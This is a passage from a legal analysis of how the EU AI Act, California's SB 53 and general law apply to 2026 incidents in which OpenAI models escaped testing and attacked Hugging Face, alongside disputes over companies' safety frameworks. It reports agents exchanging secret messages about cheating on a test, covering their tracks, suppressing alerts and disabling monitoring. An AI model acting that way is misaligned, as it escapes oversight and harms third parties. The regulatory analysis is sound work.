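| GPT-5.6 Sol | Covered only if already on the EU market when tested | Covered from the escape at the latest | Covered |
| OpenAI's prototype | Not covered | Covered from the escape, if that counts as market placement | Covered only if it shares a pre-training run with a released model |
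| Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Covered only for runs after release in the EU | Covered if the attack affected the EU | Covered after release, including their earlier development |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Not covered | Same as OpenAI's prototype, if the attack affected the EU | Same as OpenAI's prototype |

Under the last column, a company that keeps its most dangerous model in-house would avoid duties that apply to weaker models on sale. Pistillo objects to a similar result, and argues that the gap is small in practice because companies usually build a model into a system before they can do much with it internally.

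### Whether any of these readings undoes the compromise

Parliament and the Council each asked for a research exemption in their opening positions, before negotiating the duties for systemic-risk models in late 2023. The exemption was therefore a concession to companies and researchers, while supporters of stricter rules got Article 55, which includes "development". There is no sign that the negotiators discussed whether the exemption or Article 55 should prevail when a test goes wrong, and no incident had yet given them a reason to. On escapes, the Commission is probably filling a gap the negotiators left.

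Companies and campaigners lose different things under each reading of the Act. If the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU, companies lose the exemption only for tests they fail to contain. If releasing one model brings a whole laboratory under the Act, the largest companies lose the exemption entirely but keep every duty they accepted in return for it. If the exemption covers even tests of released models, campaigners lose part of Article 55 and companies keep the freedom to experiment.

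It is very unlikely that companies, or the governments that took their side, would have rejected the Act over a sentence ending the exemption when a model attacks someone else's systems. But France, Germany and Italy had already opposed binding rules for foundation models, and they would probably have resisted supervision of all unreleased research. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a Code with commitments that begin before release. This makes it harder for them to claim surprise, but it does not show what governments accepted in 2023.

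The Court of Justice can correct the Commission only if a case reaches it. If a company settled by offering binding commitments, the question would remain open for the next company. Lagodinsky told MLex that if the exemption did protect models that break out, "the AI Act would need to be updated". The Digital Omnibus came thirteen days before OpenAI's disclosure, too early to make that change, and the Commission would have to propose any new amendment.

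The company-wide reading comes closest to departing from the negotiated agreement, since it would withdraw a concession that both institutions had wanted. Applying the Act to released models and to the consequences of an escape preserves most of the exemption's value.

### The expected proceedings

On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models had included, among other things, a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Later that month, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents themselves. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged the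 documents insufficient.

*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, gives the most detail about the replies. It reports that each company received two requests and that the answers arrived on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two firms had since changed their risk assessments. The last question fits a case about risk assessment better than one about incident reports.

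On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later, reported no further step. The rules for such proceedings have been in force since 10 August. They provide for written observations on the preliminary findings and access to the file, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

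Apart from the exemption, timing would make it difficult for the Commission to fine OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Its power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, and the incidents happened between April and July. The duties already applied then, but EU law does not allow penalties that did not apply at the time of the conduct. The companies will probably raise this. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still omitted the escapes or a report that a company still had not filed.

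Binding commitments may be more useful than fines. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. Article 93 does let the Commission request a restriction or withdrawal, but that achieves nothing for a prototype that OpenAI never sold and has already deactivated. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. The Commission could secure such safeguards through binding commitments. A company might well prefer these to litigation, and so might the Commission, since an EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc may think twice before using its full powers against American firms.

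## Company safety frameworks that the law makes binding

California's SB 53 enforces rules that companies write for themselves, as well as those written by legislators. Under the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves nearly all the content to the developer. For example, it requires thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each company picks its own.

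### How a company's document becomes a duty

Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report a critical safety incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, so a company that used a model for sixty days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or sixty.

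The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that are "reasonable under the circumstances", but the exemption does not cover breaking the framework. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework could therefore be penalized for violating it, even if it avoids a penalty for saying that it complied. The good-faith wording was added in the late amendments, so legislators had honest mistakes in mind, and a court would hesitate to read the same exemption into a clause where they left it out.

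A developer may weaken its framework at any time. It must publish a justification for a material change, but nobody has to approve the justification or the new version. A company that claims only to be interpreting the old text does not have to justify anything, so it is important to tell a change from an interpretation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treats it as OpenAI's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

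OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the consequences of a High rating in a table of dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For High cyber capability, these include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

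The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

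OpenAI had already stated this position in a note in the system card. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough by itself. It then gave the "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Whether OpenAI broke its framework therefore depends mostly on whether the duty applied. Four passages are relevant to that question.

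| Passage in the framework | Strict reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk column for High cyber capability: "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of all other risks | Gives a reason for the safeguards | Sets the condition for the safeguards |
| Safeguards column: misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" | Large-scale internal use is the only condition | The condition in the risk column carries over |
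| Separate entry on long-range autonomy: possible response is a misalignment report if the model is also High in a main category | Extends the duty to biology and AI self-improvement, whose own rows lack it | Confirms that the duty needs both capabilities |
| Appendix on misaligned models: a company can show that risk is low by establishing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The company has to prove a lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process | A model without autonomy does not need the other safeguards |

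OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics allowed. The column heading labels the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only misalignment risk in the cyber row is the one that involves autonomy. Before the dispute, a hostile review of the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability, but added in a note that they might be required only if the model also had long-range autonomy. Its author described OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety, so the doubt did not come from sympathy for the company.

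Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, nevertheless wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. One point in their favour is that OpenAI explicitly limited several safeguards with "for external deployment" or "for large-scale internal deployment", but did not write "for autonomous models" beside this one.

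The appendix is the hardest passage for OpenAI to explain. It suggests that a company can support a claim that its model lacks autonomy with evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". OpenAI could reply that the appendix is only illustrative, but even on a middle reading, under which a model without autonomy needs nothing more, the company has to produce evidence that its model lacks autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said that expert judgment, including that of the company's Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the results.

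Mowshowitz objected that if a company cannot rule out that a model has a High level of autonomy, it should treat the model as having it, as OpenAI had done for cybersecurity. OpenAI instead treated the lack of proof about autonomy as a reason not to act.

The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and the system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security lab Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell which results should have counted.

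OpenAI fairly clearly broke its framework on the strict reading, while on OpenAI's own reading it may have complied but could not show it. To win a penalty, the attorney general would also have to prove that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale and that its training exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

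### Whether an author may settle its own ambiguity

Under California's Civil Code, if a contract term is still unclear after a court has applied the other rules of interpretation, the court interprets it against the party that caused the uncertainty. That party could have written more clearly and should not profit from its own vagueness. Both reasons apply to OpenAI, which wrote the framework alone and had almost ten months to correct it before the launch.

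The comparison is imperfect because nobody bargained with OpenAI over the framework or gave it anything in return for its promises. The state would also be seeking a penalty, and courts usually want a defendant to have had fair notice of the rule. But a company that wrote the rule itself would have trouble arguing that it lacked notice.

A closer parallel is how American courts treat government agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed judges to defer to an agency only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the interpretation reflects the agency's considered judgment rather than a convenient position in a lawsuit. OpenAI would struggle to meet the second condition because its clarification first appeared in the safety report for the model that needed it. Its framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final word when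 it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but not on which safeguards a covered model needs. A court enforcing SB 53 would not have to accept the group's view in any case.

The bargain behind SB 53 is another reason not to let a company decide what its own framework means. Companies avoided a standard set by the state and kept the freedom to write their own. In return, supporters got published commitments that the attorney general could enforce, and a public justification whenever a company changed them. If a company can settle a disputed clause by announcing what it meant, it can present any change as a clarification. Supporters would then lose most of what they got, while companies kept everything they won.

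Reading an unclear clause against the company places a much smaller burden on it. OpenAI could have amended its framework on launch day and published its reasons within 30 days. The published reasons were what the law's supporters got in the deal, so skipping that step is more than a technicality.

The practical objection to making companies' safety frameworks binding is that it makes detailed promises legally risky. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but complains that SB 53 punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company can respond to legal risk by writing clearer promises or emptier ones. Its choice will depend partly on whether the promises are required to have substance, and SB 53 barely requires that.

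The fairest rule is probably to let a company clarify its framework for the future by publishing a change, but to give its explanation no special weight when a court judges its past conduct. Courts would then interpret ambiguous wording against the company only when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

### The "Critical" level and the promise to halt

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a dispute arose over a higher level in the same framework, "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

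Several experts told Nolan for a *Fortune* article of 25 July that the models seemed to have reached this level. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading supported this, because a model had worked independently over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws. But he accepted that "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

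That doubt affects only the first route to the Critical level. The second route does not contain that phrase, and it fits the incident better because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But the second route still depends on "novel" and "hardened", which the framework does not define. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report.

Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He argued that the models behind the July attack plainly could act for a long time without direction, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI's earlier defence does not help it here. It could argue that testing a model is not "large-scale internal deployment". The wording plausibly allows that reading, but it would exclude the kind of work in which the escape happened.

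OpenAI then reported that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August, while preparing Astra for release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and called it the first model to receive that rating, which implies that the escaped models had never received it. OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

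Whether OpenAI halted development in between depends on how strictly one defines "halted". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many research tasks involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements. Other Astra training and testing continued because it already met those requirements.

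A strict reader would object that the framework requires a halt to "further development" without exempting any kind of work. If "cannot rule out" was enough for a High rating in February, it should also have been enough to trigger the halt on 7 August. OpenAI can answer that the same sentence ends the halt once the company has "specified" suitable safeguards. By 18 August it had specified stronger isolation from the internet and automated monitoring, which OpenAI estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff who could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes were expected to pause the activity.

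OpenAI's reading seems to respect the purpose of the promise, which was to prevent dangerous training without adequate protection. But nobody outside the company could check what "adequate" meant, because the framework contained no Critical standard when the question arose. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but by mid-August it had not yet done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned revision along with the pause. The company then wrote the missing standard, judged that it had met it, and released the model within four weeks of first raising the question.

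### Which document the law binds

Nolan's July article describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, that is true only if the law refers to a different framework. OpenAI had published another one in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and EU rules. OpenAI (2026) presented the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

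OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concentrates on harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophe starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that a company should be able to promise more than the law requires without the extra promises becoming legal duties, because otherwise it would have reason to stop making them.

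But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the Preparedness Framework qualifies whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI's newer, separate document also draws on the Preparedness Framework, and the company describes its practices through both. A court that read the law liberally, as it instructs, might well enforce both. OpenAI's argument is even weaker in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because the separate document did not exist in February.

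Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary. If courts accept this division, the framework will be enforceable under SB 53, but the policy will have no more legal force than any other public statement by the company.

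Most of the law's supporters probably expected more than that. The law's findings refer to the frameworks that major developers had "already voluntarily established", and the bill turned that practice into a duty. But the text sets no minimum level of safety, and legislators knew they were leaving the standards to the companies. A company that writes a thin framework is using the freedom that companies won. It is harder to defend a company that publishes a detailed framework and then denies that the law covers it, because the public may rely on the detailed version.

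### Weaker promises and looser interpretations

Companies have also rewritten their promises. OpenAI's 2023 framework required qualified, independent third parties to audit its evaluations. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides that a release "warrants" it and a suitable evaluator is available. The hostile review from that time called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, in its view, OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. The 2025 version also strengthened the framework by adding the safeguards against misalignment that the Midas Project later tried to enforce.

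Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It may do so only if it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

Anthropic made the largest retreat. Version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, dropped the original commitment to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

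Karnofsky's account suggests that a strict promise can distort how a company interprets the thresholds that trigger it. A company that must stop work when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Removing the promise reduces that pressure but also removes the protection that made the threshold matter.

Gallagher cites Google as an example of a company that kept the wording of its safety framework but interpreted it loosely. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said that Google had done additional evaluations. A week after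 the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

xAI's framework barred the release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. It had no legal duty to follow its framework at the time, since this was in 2025, but the same argument today could lead to a claim under SB 53. Google's reply at least rested on a factual claim about which model was running, whereas xAI added an exception after the fact.

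Independent scoring helps to show how little some of these documents promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, and the best, Anthropic's, earned only about a third of the available marks, even before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The scores measure the quality of a document, not whether the company followed it. Under SB 53, a company can easily comply with a vague framework that scores badly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, likewise found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside assessment of compliance was limited.

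### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. That threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

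This follows the policy's wording, under which an expectation is enough. It is also the more cautious approach, and close to the one Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to take on autonomy. But the company decides when its forecast is firm enough to count, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it should have made the declaration earlier.

Five days before the filing, the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

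METR's findings suggest that some acceleration was already observable, which seems to conflict with a declaration based only on expectation. Both could still be right if the threshold requires a larger speed-up than METR measured. An understatement in a risk report would not necessarily violate SB 53, because the law covers only materially misleading statements and exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

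By November, declaring the threshold probably had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier, because the company had dropped its general promise to pause. The statement also appeared in a document for investors, and a company can face serious liability for misleading them.

### What an outside reviewer could settle

METR had no legal powers, but it could examine Anthropic's internal data and reach a conclusion that differed from the company's. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. SB 53 lets companies redact documents it requires them to publish, for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the full version for five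 years, so an attorney general could later check the redacted material.

A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could establish how widely staff used GPT-5.3-Codex and how it performed on the substitute tests for autonomy. The most useful evidence would be older records of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, which OpenAI's framework commits it to keeping. The company's "intended meaning" would be much more credible if records from 2025 showed that the group already regarded autonomy as a condition for the safeguards. It would look like an excuse if the idea first appeared shortly before the launch.

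The summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the state are confidential, as are employees' reports of violations. Employees who work on safety risks can report a suspected breach to the attorney general, and they may be the only people with enough information to start a case about internal use.

The Legislature dropped regular outside audits from SB 53. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the audits were to assess whether developers followed "their own safety protocols", which is the question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An auditor could have tested OpenAI's claims about autonomy and asked the company to clarify the wording before the dispute arose, but only a court could have given a binding interpretation of it.

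Audits would do less to fix thin frameworks. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document requires so little. She points to financial reporting, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies, writes the accounting standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's approach, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but it does not explain why each company should decide what its own promises mean.

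## Lawsuits under general law where the AI statute is silent

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over models that had escaped from testing, relying on laws much older than SB 53. The state had already said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI can therefore argue that the state is using general law to regulate conduct that the negotiated statute left unregulated.

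### What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident

Under the text in AGORA, an incident is critical if it meets any one of four descriptions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Subject | SB 53's wording | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported death or injury |
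| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Control lost, but no reported death or injury |
| Deception | A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"; deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count | Arguable |

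Besides meeting the statute's numeric thresholds, a catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face attack was the second kind of conduct and probably the third as well, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near the $1 billion threshold. A fall in the value of a victim's shares does not count towards the threshold.

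The statute's words do not support KQED's report in July that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exclusion appears only in the description of deception, so it does not affect the other three. It also covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, but it had not asked them to get past its own security.

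The exclusion's obvious purpose is to let a company test whether its model will deceive it without having to report every deception. That purpose doesn't require excusing an attack on a third party that the test was never meant to produce. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the filters off invites a model to attack any barrier it meets, but that stretches the word "designed".

KQED was right that the incident lacked the deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage that most of the definition requires. But its summary left out the part about deception, which requires no injury. According to an independent review cited in Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), several hundred agents exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the test. Politico also describes them as scheming to cover their tracks. If they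 were hiding this from OpenAI, the remaining question is whether their conduct showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that stealing the answers to a test reveals little about the chance of a billion-dollar disaster. The state could answer that an attack by hundreds of agents, without human direction, is a smaller version of the kind of event the definition of catastrophic risk describes.

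A later disclosure may fit the description better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work at the time, the exclusion would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

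### From investigation to lawsuit

In a multistate letter of 4 August, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, attorneys general from other states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta said that developers must make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". The EU's dispute over the same attack depends on an exemption for testing before release. In his statement, Bonta recognised no such exemption in California's general law.

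In its complaint, the state dismisses the answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

California's complaint against OpenAI is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint and describes two claims.

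The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents access other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category covering conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services.

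None of these accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, or any reliance on OpenAI's safety framework or the undertakings it gave the state in 2025. Both could still become evidence, because the state has to show what OpenAI promised to prove that the promises were misleading. Some allegations also overlap with SB 53. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to adopt policies or contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

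The state may have chosen the older laws for practical reasons. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only a financial penalty from a developer. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would also reopen the argument over what the framework means. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to change its conduct. The state is asking for such an order, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

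The penalties could be small. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these as one violation each by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court that counted every misleading statement separately could reach a far larger sum. Bonta has called the 80 cases "known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

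### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. The objection is a weak defence to the legal claims, because a practice can be unfair even if the whole industry follows it. It is a better argument about remedies, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to test as before, although they would probably take notice.

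Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company denies stonewalling, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state cites as a counterexample an agent that hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

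In these statements OpenAI did not argue that SB 53 protects it. In August it had asked California to strengthen the statute with more explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get around other organisations' security, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). The proposal can help either side. It suggests that OpenAI thought SB 53 did not yet clearly require such monitoring, but it also makes it difficult for the company to say that it had bargained for freedom from monitoring and wanted to keep it.

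### Two other suits under general law

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable although it had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint makes ten claims in more than 80 pages.

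A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued in San Francisco at the end of September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

| | California | Florida | LASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, plus 100 unnamed parties | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally | OpenAI |
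| Conduct | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it | Marketing and design of ChatGPT | The Hugging Face attack |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Florida's consumer protection act; negligence; strict liability; fraudulent misrepresentation; public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law, citing California's anti-hacking statute |
| Civil penalties sought | $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Up to $10,000 per violation | None reported; asks for an order against unauthorised access |

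Florida's case is more conventional, since consumer protection law covers companies that mislead their customers. It also raises less difficulty about negotiated statutes, because SB 53 and similar laws address catastrophes. OpenAI could hardly argue that legislators had considered bad medical advice from a chatbot and decided to allow it. Eight other states brought similar suits over ChatGPT in October, Reuters reports. California's suit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

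Florida sues "exclusively" under its own law, but its complaint cites federal statutes to show what public policy requires. A state can cite a statute this way without claiming that the defendant broke it. The same technique could be useful in California.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property. This makes LASST's case harder than California's, because LASST says that, to its knowledge, nobody has hacked it.

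### California's safe-harbour rule

A company can defeat a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if a more specific law protects what it did. The leading case is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). Los Angeles Cellular, one of two companies licensed to provide mobile service in the area, sold phones below cost to attract subscribers. Competitors that sold phones but not service could not make up such losses, and they sued under both a below-cost selling statute and the Unfair Competition Law. The California Supreme Court held that the below-cost selling statute applied only if the company had meant to harm competitors or competition, which the trial court had not found. It still let the unfairness claim go forward.

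The Court said a specific law would have blocked that claim only if it barred the claim or clearly permitted the conduct. Judges may not use the general law to overrule legislators who have permitted some conduct or "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". But a law that merely fails to forbid the conduct does not block a claim. The Court gave the example of the statute that defines robbery, which does not make murder unlawful but does not make it lawful either.

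In *Lopez v. Nissan* (2011), drivers complained that their odometers overstated the distance they had driven. A California appeals court rejected the claim because the error was within a tolerance set by legislators and regulators, and state law treated readings within that tolerance as correct.

OpenAI would need to show that SB 53's thresholds work like that tolerance, but they instead determine which risks a company has to plan for and which incidents it has to report. SB 53 does not make a cyberattack causing less than $1 billion in damage acceptable, just as a rule requiring hospitals to report serious infections would not permit them to cause minor ones.

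SB 53 also expressly makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law both existed when legislators wrote this clause.

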